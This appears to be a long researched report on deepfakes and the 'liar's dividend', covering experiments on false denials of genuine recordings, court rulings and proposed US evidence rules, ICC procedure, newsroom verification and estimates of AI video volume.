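Surveys ask about video in general, and their questions often measure something other than distrust. *Deepfakes* (2026), a survey of 2,012 people in Germany by eco, an association of internet companies, found that a majority expect AI manipulation to deceive them. YouGov conducted the interviews in July and August 2026. Expecting to be deceived is a worry about mistaking fakes for genuine videos. Someone with that worry might start to doubt genuine videos, or might go on believing what they see.

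People are also realistic to expect that fakes will sometimes fool them. Before Xue and colleagues' viewers saw any clips, they predicted that they would get 62% right on average, and they scored 62.5%. People who expect to be fooled sometimes have not necessarily become cynical about recordings. The German survey was taken only once, so its figure is no evidence that distrust has risen since the tools improved.

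Trust in news organisations is a less direct measure of trust in recordings. People can lose faith in a newspaper because of its politics, its mistakes or its owner, without ever thinking about deepfakes. The usual surveys of trust in news therefore don't show whether people believe genuine videos less than they used to.

Doubt about video could help established newsrooms. If viewers follow Harris's advice to judge a video by its source, they would probably rely more on broadcasters they know as videos from strangers become less believable. Someone could then tell a survey that online video is unreliable while trusting the evening news more than before.

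One experiment suggests that deepfakes can make news from reliable outlets less credible even when those outlets didn't publish the fakes. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Miotto, Priante and Li, 2025) found that people generally considered news from reliable sources more credible and shared it more, but that plausible deepfakes on the same platform weakened this advantage, especially when the deepfakes were labeled.

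## Can a guilty person escape by calling a genuine recording fake?

A guilty person who calls a genuine recording fake might convince people, leave them unsure, or just give his supporters an excuse to stand by him. Researchers have tested such claims by showing people genuine written reports or videos about politicians, followed by a false claim that they were fake. The claims helped the politicians in some experiments, more reliably against written reports than against video.

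### Denying a written story and denying a video

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the first experiments on the liar's dividend. They ran five between February 2021 and November 2022, with more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal over a politician's insensitive or embarrassing remark. The scandals involved two Democrats and two Republicans, none still in office or running for it. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a clip of the remark and others read about it. Some participants then read a denial that the researchers had written for the politician, while others saw no reply.

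There were two kinds of denial. One suggested that there is so much misinformation that nobody can be sure what is true. The other blamed the politician's opponents and invited supporters to rally round. Afterwards, participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

The table shows how much each denial raised support compared with no reply. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

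| Scandal and style of denial | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Written report, uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Written report, blaming opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Video, uncertainty | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video, blaming opponents | No significant effect | +0.14 |

*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, the researchers' Brookings article, gives the 2021 result more plainly. Of the people who read about the scandal, 44% said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Even people from the opposing party softened a little, although on average they still didn't support the politician.

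Only one of the four tests with video found a benefit, and it was part of the later experiment. By then, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. The later experiment also took place just after the 2022 elections, when blaming opponents may have worked unusually well, and it recruited people through a different website. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain the change.

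The clearest gains therefore depend little on generative video. A politician who calls a written story fake news doesn't need anyone to believe in deepfakes. Calling a video a deepfake is a bolder claim, because it implies that somebody took the trouble to make one.

Another of the experiments, with 2,996 people and written reports only, compared three replies. Falsely claiming misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising and 0.06 more than a plain denial, though the second gap was small enough to be chance. Some of the "liar's dividend" may therefore be the ordinary benefit of lying, which existed long before AI. But plain denials may also work better now that people distrust so much of what they see, and the experiment couldn't test that.

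Support rose even though belief in the story did not change significantly in most of the experiments. In the last one, people were asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who thought so fell from 44% to about 35%, again for written reports.

General trust in the media did not measurably fall when a politician called a story misinformation instead of staying silent. Trust was lower than after an apology, but that may be because an apology confirms that reporters got the story right. One denial in a survey is a weak test of how years of denials might affect trust. Adding a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the gain in support, although the gain in that experiment was already small.

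### Lying compared with apologising

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it was too early to conclude that such claims fail against video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a short genuine clip of an American politician slurring words and pausing while speaking. The politician was either Dade Phelan, then speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a state representative in Connecticut. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

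Politicians who said a clip of them was a deepfake scored about 4.2 out of 7 for leadership, compared with 3.0 for those who apologised. The claim also made people more inclined to think the clip had been manipulated, with an average rating of about 4.7, against 3.7 after an apology, on a scale where 4 meant "undecided".

So the lie left the average participant unsure, leaning slightly towards "manipulated". People who read Phelan's apology still rated his clip 4.1, almost exactly undecided, even though an apology implies that the footage is real. Slurred speech can look like slowed-down footage, so this clip may have seemed odd from the start.

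Believing the lie accounted for only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings. Reading the deepfake claim raised suspicion of the clip by 0.94 points, and each extra point of suspicion went with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two gives about 0.20 of the total 1.22-point difference. Even that share is uncertain, because people who already thought a politician seemed capable may have been more willing to believe the denial.

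The remaining five-sixths may reflect the effect of apologizing more than the effect of claiming a deepfake, which could reconcile the two sets of results. Schiff and colleagues compared a deepfake claim with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an admission of guilt. Suppose a politician who said nothing would have scored 4.1 for leadership. The deepfake claim would then raise his score by 0.1 compared with silence, too little for most experiments to detect, and by 1.2 compared with an apology.

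An apology is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. In the same comparison with written scandals, the American researchers found that the false claim gained only 0.10 standard deviations. The German gain was about ten times as large. The two studies used different scandals and questions. A politician who admits to an offensive remark may still seem capable of doing the job, but one who apologises for seeming drunk at work confirms a weakness in the quality that the German participants were rating.

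The German participants were also judging two unfamiliar politicians from another country, so they had little reason to defend or attack either one, and few could have seen the clips before. Respondents in the American experiments rated half of the videos as somewhat familiar, and people find it harder to dismiss something they already know. The opening example of the planning official is closer to the German case, because few residents know much about him and the video is new to them.

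Neither team compared silence, a plain denial, a deepfake claim and an apology as responses to the same video. The German experiment didn't include a plain denial, so it can't show whether "it's a deepfake" works better than "I was sober". Both sets of data predate the current video tools. Brookings suggests that deepfake claims may work better as awareness grows, which is plausible, but people may also learn to discount an excuse they hear often.

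### When somebody else makes the claim

An accused politician has an obvious motive to lie, so a denial may be more persuasive from someone who seems neutral. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested this with 788 people in the Netherlands. Everyone watched a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, then a senior European Union official, promoting its climate policy. Some also read an invented fact-check, which claimed either that the video contained errors or that the "climate lobby" had used AI to put words in Timmermans's mouth.

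Both versions made the video less credible by about the same amount. In a pretest with 108 people, those who saw no fact-check rated its credibility 4.4 out of 7, and those who read the deepfake claim rated it 3.8. In the main experiment, the video was still less credible three days later. The claim also made the video less credible to people who first read it three days after watching.

Participants found the deepfake accusation harder to believe than the accusation of error, but it did just as much damage. Calling a video fake may therefore make people wary of it without persuading them that it is fake. The damage was, if anything, greater among people who thought climate change was urgent and so had most reason to agree with Timmermans.

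Support for the climate policy did not change. People could doubt the video and keep their opinion because they had other reasons for it. Two groups that had seen the same material in the first round gave significantly different ratings, so chance may account for some of the effect.

A person's enemies can also claim that genuine recordings of them are fake. In Sudan, supporters of the army spread a false rumour early in the civil war that Hemedti, who leads the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that any new footage of him was fake. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports. Among 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began, only 52.6% believed it was real. The others distrusted it or weren't sure. They didn't all suspect AI, because some rumours involved a double, a twin or a robot.

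Mohamed thinks people believed the rumour largely because they wanted to. Some saw Hemedti's death as a just punishment, and others hoped it would end the war. A guilty politician who calls a genuine recording fake can't usually count on people wanting so much to believe the claim.

### Four denials by public figures

Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, failed to discredit a leaked audio recording in July 2023. In it, he and two other men talked in embarrassing terms about the 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol posted a "joint public statement" on X that called the recording an AI fake. He argued that samples of their voices were easy to find and that anyone could now imitate a voice, even a dead person's. Later investigations found that the recording was genuine.

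Of 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement that Mohamed analysed, 91.4% expressed distrust of it and 1.9% accepted it. Many people pointed out that the voices overlapped in a way that AI could not yet imitate, a reasonable argument in 2023 that would be weak today. Others told Ardol that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake, which is similar to Harris's argument that the likelihood of a fake depends on whether anyone has a motive to make it.

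The replies are weak evidence of what the Sudanese public thought. People who reply to a politician on X may be unusually hostile, and other users decide which replies get the most likes. Commenters also distrusted a post containing an actual audio deepfake (82.1%), mostly because they disliked the man who posted it or disagreed with him. Only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. Ardol's denial may have failed because people already thought badly of him, and a popular politician might have done better with the same denial.

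In September 2025, Donald Trump suggested that AI had produced a video showing someone throwing things out of a White House window. His own press office had already told reporters that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. This made the video easy to authenticate, and Trump gained nothing obvious by denying it, since the scene was harmless. He then said openly that he might blame AI for future problems, according to the blog of the marketing agency Winsome Marketing.

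A video that emerged in early 2026 shows a man massaging a woman's feet on a private jet. Viewers identified him as the Nigerian senator Adams Oshiomhole, whose media office called the video a "poorly crafted AI fake". PRNigeria rated that claim misleading after a forensic check, according to Economic Confidential's *PRNigeria Fact-Check*. Dubawa's *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated* (2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion than its title suggests. It found too little evidence that AI had made the video, and Dubawa's multimedia experts thought that someone had probably filmed it with a hidden camera.

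A video with no detectable signs of AI may still be fake, since good fakes may leave few. The woman's own account is stronger evidence. Nigerian media reported that she had posted the clip with the caption "Video wasn't AI but okay, believe your senator." Dubawa wrote to her to confirm this but had received no answer when it published. The denial did not convince the fact-checkers, but neither check measured what voters thought. The denial may also have backfired, because a dispute over whether a video is real gives people another reason to watch it.

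An older case shows how hard it is to judge whether a denial worked. In 2017, Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, dismissed recordings of himself making derogatory comments about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes". Experts confirmed that the recordings were real, but Fouts stayed in office and won re-election in 2019. Some voters may have believed him, but others may have disliked the remarks and voted for him anyway, or never heard the tapes. His denial also owed little to AI, because most people had not yet heard of deepfakes.

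These cases show that public figures try the excuse, sometimes over trivial matters, but not that it often works. Two of the four recordings were audio only, which is easier to fake than video and gives listeners no picture to check.

### Denials that may be true

Other cases that people cite as examples of the liar's dividend may not involve a lie. Muharrem İnce, a candidate for president of Turkey, withdrew from the 2023 election after an explicit video circulated, and said that it was a deepfake. Whether the clip was real matters, because if it was fake, İnce was telling the truth and was a victim of direct harm. Liberty Nation's *Deepfake defense blaming artificial intelligence* argues that it doesn't matter, because blaming AI lets a politician avoid accountability, but the claim didn't save İnce's candidacy, whether or not the clip was real.

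A dispute in the Indian state of Punjab is similarly hard to classify. In June 2026, opposition politicians circulated a video that they said showed the chief minister, Bhagwant Mann. According to IANS's *Technical analysis established individual seen in video not CM Mann* (2026), a minister in Mann's government replied that two laboratories had examined the video and found that the man in it was someone else. The laboratories' official recognition gives the findings some weight, but Mann's own side announced them, so an outsider can't tell from this whether the denial was true.

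A leader can also cast doubt on recordings without denying any particular one. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said that AI-generated images of events that never happened had circulated. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he did not say which images he meant. Some images apparently were fake, but news organisations had also documented real fires and looting. Macron may have been accurate, but viewers who heard him had no way of telling which clips to distrust, so his warning could weaken their belief in the genuine ones too.

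Innocent people need others to believe them when they say a video is fake. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed fabricated scandals about an innocent politician to 2,085 people. The fake videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation, while written fakes did not, and it made no difference whether the forger had used AI or simpler editing. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. Together with the American experiments, this suggests that video is hard to explain away whether or not it is genuine. If viewers believed denials more readily, they would let off more guilty politicians but also clear more innocent ones.

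If everyone caught on a recording blames AI, listeners can't tell from the denial who is innocent and have to judge the recording by other means, such as where it came from. Zimbabwe may be close to that point. Mbofana (2026), in *Has AI now created a world of fake or unreliable evidence?*, says that nearly all prominent Zimbabweans caught in leaked audio now blame AI. This is a columnist's impression, not a count, and some of the recordings may be fake.

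Even checking a video's source can mislead. In January 2026, an X account in the name of "Emily Thompson" posted a video accusing the president of Cyprus, Nikos Christodoulides, of corruption. Cyprus Mail's *Fact Check Cyprus leaked video not AI generated but source is dubious* (2026) reports that fact-checkers were "almost 100 per cent certain" the video involved no AI. Politis' *What fact checkers found in the leaked video* reports that the account's profile picture appeared to be AI-generated and that the account had very few followers before the leak. Somebody who judged the video only by its source would have rejected footage that was almost certainly authentic. Editing can still make authentic footage misleading, so the fact-checkers' finding didn't settle whether the accusation was fair.

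### Why successful denials are hard to find

A list of known false denials will contain mostly denials that failed, because a denial is only known to be false once someone has established that the recording is genuine, and that usually makes the denial less convincing. When a denial succeeds, reporters may drop the story and the public may remember the recording as a fake.

The effect on a list of cases could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 guilty people call genuine recordings fake and 40 of them escape. Investigators later authenticate 80% of the recordings in the 60 failed cases, but only 10% of those in the 40 successful ones. The public record then holds 48 failures and four successes. Anyone who counted them would conclude that the excuse works about 8% of the time, when the true rate is 40%.

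Known cases also come mostly from national politics, where reporters, opponents and fact-checkers all have reasons to examine a recording. Local officials, employers and police officers get less attention, so a denial may only need to make the matter too much trouble to pursue. Similarly, *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that a defendant's claim of fakery can delay a trial and force expensive arguments between experts without persuading the judges.

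Experiments avoid this problem, because researchers know the recording is genuine and can count everyone who believes the denial. But they have mostly tested mild scandals, presented the denial straight after the evidence, and measured opinions within minutes. No participant had to decide whether to open an investigation or sack anyone. The planning official would not appear on any list of false denials, because the only thing left on record is a video that he said was fake.

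## What does doubt cost courts, investigators and newsrooms?

Unlike the townspeople, who could shrug off a disputed video, a judge has to decide whether the court can use it and give reasons. Court rulings are therefore a good place to see how much work it takes to get a recording believed, and what happens when nobody does that work.

### How a video becomes evidence

Before a court can use a video, the party offering it must authenticate it by giving evidence that it is what they claim. Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes the standard in US federal courts as low. The trial judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the video genuine, and leaves the final decision to the jurors. A witness can say that the video matches what she saw, somebody who knows a voice can identify it, or a technician can explain how the camera system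 works. The resident who filmed the planning official could probably meet this standard just by testifying. An anonymous clip is harder to authenticate because nobody can answer questions about it.

State courts have their own rules. In February 2026, New York's highest court excluded three videos whose maker never testified. Chief Judge Wilson (2026) writes in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* that FBI agents investigating the trade in child abuse images found the videos on the computer of a Syracuse man, who said he had spent years hacking into home security cameras. The clips came from one family's living room, were dated 2019, and appeared to show a man sexually abusing his partner's 14-year-old daughter.

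The mother identified her daughter and her boyfriend in still pictures, and a police investigator who visited the house found that the living room matched. The daughter denied that anything had happened. The family court accepted the videos, found that the mother had failed to protect her children, and placed both in foster care.

The higher court reversed this by four votes to three. Neither the hacker nor the boyfriend had testified. The clips came from a longer recording that nobody had recovered, and the FBI didn't find them for about two and a half years. An FBI agent said he had noticed no tampering, but nobody had asked him whether he had looked for it or knew how to. The majority added that a matching living room now proves less than it once did, because forgers build deepfakes from footage of real places.

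The judges did not find that the videos were fake. Either the county lost genuine videos that were its only evidence of abuse, or forged videos had kept two children from their mother. The case had taken four years. The daughter had turned 18 in that time, and her brother was still in foster care.

In a dissent, Judge Shirley Troutman noted that nobody had used the word "deepfake" in the family court. She warned that the ruling would create "new and perhaps insurmountable hurdles" for video evidence and that children would suffer as a result. According to amNewYork's *Child abuse ruling splits state high court*, Judge Madeline Singas pointed to the limits of AI at the time of the events. The majority replied that tools for making realistic fakes were widely available by 2022, when New York police obtained the clips.

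Deepfakes probably did not decide the case. In 1999, the same court had excluded a shop's security tape of a robbery, although the owner had given it to police within two weeks and had no apparent reason to alter it. He had died before the trial and couldn't testify. The hacker's clips had a far less reliable chain of custody, and the court might have excluded them in any year. Wilson also says that the right testimony could have authenticated them, so some of the loss came from questions that the county's lawyers didn't ask.

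The remark about matching rooms may matter more in future cases, because comparing a video with the place it shows takes little effort. Lexipol, which provides policies and training to American police, advises officers to establish where a video came from, how it reached them and what happened to it on the way. They may sometimes need an expert to do this.

### When one side says "deepfake"

Other courts have mostly rejected claims of fakery made without evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) collects recent rulings for the judges and lawyers who draft changes to the federal rules. Four of those rulings show how courts responded to such claims.

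| Case | The objection | How the court responded |
|---|---|---|
| DeMissie v. Ford, Nevada | Somebody had inserted fake speech into police and casino footage of a confrontation | Rejected the claim after reading technical statements and watching the footage |
| State v. Amyda, Iowa | A video of sexual abuse might be a deepfake | Found no evidence of forgery and upheld the use of the video |
| United States v. Martinez, California | Wiretap recordings might be altered or AI-made | Refused a request to inspect the recording equipment, but let the defendant make the argument to the jury |
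| Burnley v. Valentin, Virginia | A recorded phone call contained a fake of the defendant's voice | Accepted the recording after a witness identified the voice |

All four objections failed, but answering them took work. In the Nevada case, the plaintiff pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the footage and said he had never spoken the words heard in it. In response, a police systems administrator gave a sworn statement, the casino's owner submitted a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage.

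The Virginia court held a hearing, but identifying a voice is a weak test when a clone can fool people who know the speaker. In Iowa, the defendant also told the jury, without evidence, that the video was fake. Even if a judge rejects an objection, jurors may still have the doubt it raised.

Court disputes over whether a recording is a deepfake are still rare. In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges, and 931 of them (45%) replied. Only 15 said that anyone in their cases had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. Those judges had seen 24 to 28 challenges in total in 2024 and 2025, and ten of them had seen only one. Some of the challenged items may really have been fake. The survey couldn't count lawyers who left out a genuine video because they didn't want to fight over it.

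A serious dispute may need a forensic examination. In a Forbes article quoted in the committee's papers, the digital forensics expert Lars Daniel recommends examining the phone or computer that made a recording, not just the file. A genuine photograph is usually stored with thousands of others that have consistent dates, file names and location data, and the operating system tracks which program created it. Even this can fail if somebody photographs a fake on a screen, because the phone records it as a new picture.

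Examining a recording requires access to the device and a specialist's time. If this cost $5,000 (an invented figure), it would be 0.25% of the sum at stake in a $2 million business dispute, but more than the value of a tenant's $4,000 claim. The tenant might sensibly abandon a genuine video, and the landlord would benefit from the doubt without having to convince anyone that the video was fake.

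### Fakes that reach the court

Courts also have to catch fake recordings. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing case, the plaintiffs submitted videos of a supposed witness. They had no lawyer, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's speech was robotic and her mouth did not match her words. The judge could compare the videos with an apparently genuine one of the same witness, which the plaintiffs had also submitted.

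One file's metadata indicated that an iPhone 6 had recorded it. But EDRM, an electronic evidence organisation, explains that the plaintiffs' account depended on Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that needed at least an iPhone 15 Pro. Kolakowski dismissed the lawsuit in September 2025 and refused to reconsider in November, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

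Kolakowski remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. The fakes she identified were clumsy, and a better one might have gone undetected.

In Texas, an informant gave the US government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. AI may not have been involved, but generative tools make this kind of forgery easier. The court file for the dropped case did not include the reason for dropping it, and the details came out only when the informant was sentenced in January 2026. A search of published rulings for forged recordings would have missed this case.

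### The argument for waiting

The committee has drafted Rule 901(c) for disputes over deepfakes. A party who says that AI fabricated a recording would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they did, the other side would have to convince the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic.

The first requirement protects genuine recordings from baseless objections. The second keeps out more fakes but can also exclude genuine recordings. Suppose a judge sees ten disputed videos and correctly thinks that each has a 40% chance of being genuine. Under the present rule, all ten could go to the jury, because a reasonable juror might accept them. Under the draft, if the objectors had produced enough evidence, the judge would exclude all ten, which on average would be six fakes and four genuine videos.

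A separate draft, Rule 707, covers evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a program's comparison of two paintings. If no expert testified about such evidence, it would still have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. In May 2026, the committee revised this draft but put off a decision on it, and chose not to propose the deepfake rule for now. In June, its parent committee sent Rule 707 back for more study alongside the deepfake question, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium scheduled for October on whether either rule is needed.

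Furman wants to wait mainly because few courts have had to deal with deepfakes. The Iowa ruling also suggests that judges can reject unsupported claims without a new rule. Five of the 15 judges who had dealt with a deepfake challenge (33%) wanted the rules changed, compared with 55% of the judges who had not dealt with one. The group of 15 is small, but its members had tried using the existing rules.

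The legal scholar Ed Cheng argues that if fakes become common, jurors will adjust by relying less on a recording itself and more on the witness who presents it, much as Harris expects viewers to judge videos by their source. Courts already rely on cross-examination and experts to deal with other evidence that jurors tend to misjudge, such as eyewitness identifications.

Judges also have ways to stop lawyers from spreading general doubt. In 2019, a federal appeals court agreed that a trial judge could exclude a demonstration of how easily someone could fake text messages, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In 2021, another federal court overturned a judgment after a defence lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Overturning a judgment protects the plaintiff but may require a second trial.

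The argument against waiting is that rule changes take years. The deepfake rule could not have taken effect before December 2028, even if the committee had released it for public comment in May 2026. The committee's papers warn that jurors may be fooled while they are still learning how far to trust recordings. Furman's compromise is to keep a draft ready, which saves some time, but the draft would still have to pass the later stages of approval.

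Waiting is easier to defend as a response to baseless objections, which most of the judges in these cases rejected. It is riskier with good forgeries, because judges can't report fakes they never noticed. A lack of reported cases therefore doesn't show that courts are keeping fakes out.

### Doubt at the International Criminal Court

Recordings can be especially hard to replace at the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, because witnesses may be dead, displaced or afraid to testify. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a paper from the University of Tehran's law and political science department, uses the term "synthetic doubt" for the objection that a recording may have been made with AI. The court's judges have not yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind.

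An objection that a recording is fake can help the accused even if it fails. Prosecutors may have to find the original file, obtain records from a social network and call an expert, all of which delay the trial. The judges may then admit the recording but give it less weight. Suppose they need to be 95% sure to convict, and would be 97% sure if a video were genuine but 40% sure without it. If the objection leaves them with even a 5% suspicion that the video is fake, their confidence falls to about 94% (0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 40%). Real judges don't calculate guilt this way, but the example shows that an objection they think is probably wrong could still change a verdict.

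The costs can also hurt a defendant who rightly claims that a recording is forged. The forgery may be hard to expose if the prosecution has the original file and the defence can't afford an expert. The paper therefore proposes a three-stage procedure in which anyone who objects to a recording must give a reason but doesn't have to prove forgery.

1. The party offering the recording explains where it came from, how they collected and preserved it, and any known use of AI to edit it. The more the case depends on the recording, the more they have to show. A missing provenance record would normally not count against footage from a conflict.
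2. The objector gives a specific reason for doubt, such as inconsistent file data or a credible detector alert about part of the recording. If the other side holds the original file, the judges should consider ordering access to it before rejecting the objection as too vague.
3. The judges choose a check that fits the importance of the recording and the seriousness of the doubt. They might order the release of collection notes, hear an expert or give the recording less weight. They would exclude it only in exceptional cases.

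One difficulty is that the court's founding treaty forbids making the accused prove innocence or rebut the charges. The paper argues that giving a reason is different from proving that a recording is fake, and likens giving a reason to the existing duty to tell the court in advance about an alibi. Giving a reason is also easier than meeting the American draft's standard, which requires enough evidence to support a finding of forgery.

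The paper tests the procedure on the court's 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli over alleged executions in Libya shown in social media videos. Under the procedure, the accused couldn't just say that execution videos can be faked. He would have to identify a problem with these videos, such as missing originals or versions that didn't match.

That may not filter out many objections. Messaging apps often strip data from files, and social networks compress them, so a lot of genuine conflict footage has gaps a lawyer could point to. The paper says such gaps may be innocent but still lists missing originals and unexplained compression among the possible grounds for objection. The procedure would therefore save time only if judges kept most of the resulting checks short.

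### When journalists and investigators have to prove that a video is real

Newsrooms and human rights groups usually can't order anyone to hand over a phone or testify. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a service that helps journalists and fact-checkers examine suspicious material. WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) reports that about a third of the cases sent to the service involve authentic media that somebody had wrongly called AI-generated.

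So a substantial part of the service's caseload consists of real recordings. The figure doesn't mean that a third of all suspected fakes are genuine, because people probably send in the cases they can't settle themselves. The figure covers audio as well as video.

Some of the false accusations were honest mistakes. The public comment attributes them to "political actors or confused audiences". WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026) focuses more on people who deny that an event happened and leave human rights and humanitarian groups to prove that it did. It also describes innocent confusion, such as when someone makes a playful AI meme from a protest and others share it as real.

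During the conflict between Israel and Iran, many people online claimed that a viral video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a coffee shop was a deepfake. WITNESS found no evidence of manipulation and concluded from the available indicators that the video was authentic.

In a NewsGuard test that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules includes in its papers, three chatbots failed to recognize most videos from OpenAI's Sora as AI-generated after NewsGuard removed the visible watermark. Grok missed 95% of them, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. Newer versions may do better.

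With error rates like these, a chatbot's failure to flag a video is very weak evidence that the video is genuine. Suppose ChatGPT never mistakes genuine videos for fakes, and a viewer thinks a video is equally likely to be either. If ChatGPT doesn't flag the video, the viewer should be only 52% sure that it is genuine (1 ÷ 1.925). Under the same assumptions, the figure for Gemini is 56%. The test used only fakes, so it didn't measure how often chatbots call genuine footage AI-generated, the mistake people made about Netanyahu's video.

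The Associated Press's fact-checking team still uses reverse image searches, standard verification tools and outside experts, according to Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*. The team is seeing more AI material, but most of the increase is crude and easy to recognise. Better fakes take more work to identify because old clues, such as extra fingers, have disappeared.

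Detection software can't always resolve doubts about a recording. Wojciak and anlen (2025) write in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that detection still lags behind the tools that make fakes. According to WITNESS, leaked phone calls are particularly difficult because of background noise, heavy compression and a shortage of test data in local languages. Its service examined suspected fake calls connected with elections in Bolivia and Iraq in 2025.

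Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI* warns that investigators who are too cautious could exclude important footage, while relying on one deepfake could badly damage the credibility of an investigation or trial. A newspaper that can't verify a clip in time can often report the event from other sources. But a human rights group that is equally cautious may leave an attack out of the record if its only evidence is one video from a stranger.

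## How does the balance change as fakes become common?

Most of the evidence on fraud and lost trust comes from years when few people could make a convincing video. Two releases in 2025 let many more people make one. Google's Veo 3 generated sound along with the picture, and OpenAI's Sora 2 came with an app where users watched and remixed one another's ten-second AI clips. The app topped Apple's download chart within 72 hours, according to *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026).

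OpenAI closed the app in spring 2026, but by then other services were making far more video. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measured from the feed* that text-to-video services will produce 6.2 to 9.5 billion clips in 2026.

### How many clips the tools make

Only a small part of that estimate is based on measurement. Over 54 days between February and April, Coignion and colleagues recorded 3.3 million public videos on Sora's feed, a rate of 22 million a year. They also watched a counter on the home page of HeyGen, another video service, for 90 days, which implied 111 million a year. The two rates add up to 133 million videos a year, about 2% of the low estimate. The rest comes from companies' own published figures, with a single product, xAI's Grok Imagine, accounting for about 3.8 billion clips. Companies have an incentive to report heavy use, and outsiders can't easily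 check their figures.

The estimate covers the number of clips made rather than watched, and it does not separate harmless clips, such as a dancing cat, from deceptive ones, such as an invented flood. It also leaves out the tools fraudsters mostly use, which edit existing footage or animate a talking head. It is therefore a better guide to how often people might come across AI video than to the number of deepfakes.

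In their main projection, Coignion and colleagues assume that AI video output doubles every year until 2029, which they call a modest assumption. But people won't have twice as many hours to watch video, so how much AI video they see depends on what the platforms choose to show them.

### Where the figure of 8 million deepfakes came from

Articles about deepfakes often say that people shared 8 million of them in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. The 8 million figure was originally a forecast, and the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* presented it as one in early 2025. In February 2026, the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* called it an estimate of how many had actually been shared. Another UK government page states it as fact. None of the three explains where the number came from.

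The 8 million figure most likely comes from repeated doubling. Proofly's *The Emerging Threat Landscape 2024 2025* attributes the 500,000 figure to a company called DeepMedia and describes the 8 million as consistent with deepfakes doubling every six months. Four doublings in two years turn 500,000 into exactly 8 million. If the figure was calculated this way, it is a projection rather than a count of deepfakes in 2025.

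Lyu (2026), writing about how realistic deepfakes had become, then credited the figure to the security firm DeepStrike. But Khalil (2025), in *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, a DeepStrike page updated this November, explains that the firm had only repeated the British government's estimate. Khalil also corrects the growth rate of about 900% a year that some articles give for the estimate. Going from 500,000 to 8 million in two years means quadrupling each year, which is annual growth of 300%, whereas 900% would have produced 50 million.

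### How much of what people see is AI-made

Researchers have measured the share of AI content in a few places, mostly in 2025.

| Where | When | Sample | AI-made share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | June 2025 | Top 30 search results for each of 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland | About 25% |
| YouTube Shorts | Around October 2025 | First 500 videos in the feed of one new account | 21% |
| X | 2021 to January 2026 | Video posts that users had flagged as misleading | 12.8% |
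| Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation | Study published in October 2026 | Its published fact-checks | 24%, including suspected AI |

The TikTok figure comes from *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, for which Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) searched general hashtags such as #health and #history and judged the results by hand. They counted still images as well as video. More than 80% of the AI content they found on TikTok and Instagram was photorealistic, and accounts that specialise in mass-producing AI content posted most of it. Instagram's top results contained only 13 AI posts, so one platform's share is a poor guide to another's.

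The YouTube figure comes from Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software. The Decoder reports that 104 of the 500 videos were AI-generated. YouTube had no information about the new account's tastes, so regular users may see more or fewer AI-generated videos. The 2025 shares may also be out of date, because platforms have begun to act against "slop", meaning cheap, mass-produced AI content. According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of what people mean by the word, Pinterest has added filters for slop and YouTube's chief executive has made managing it a priority for 2026.

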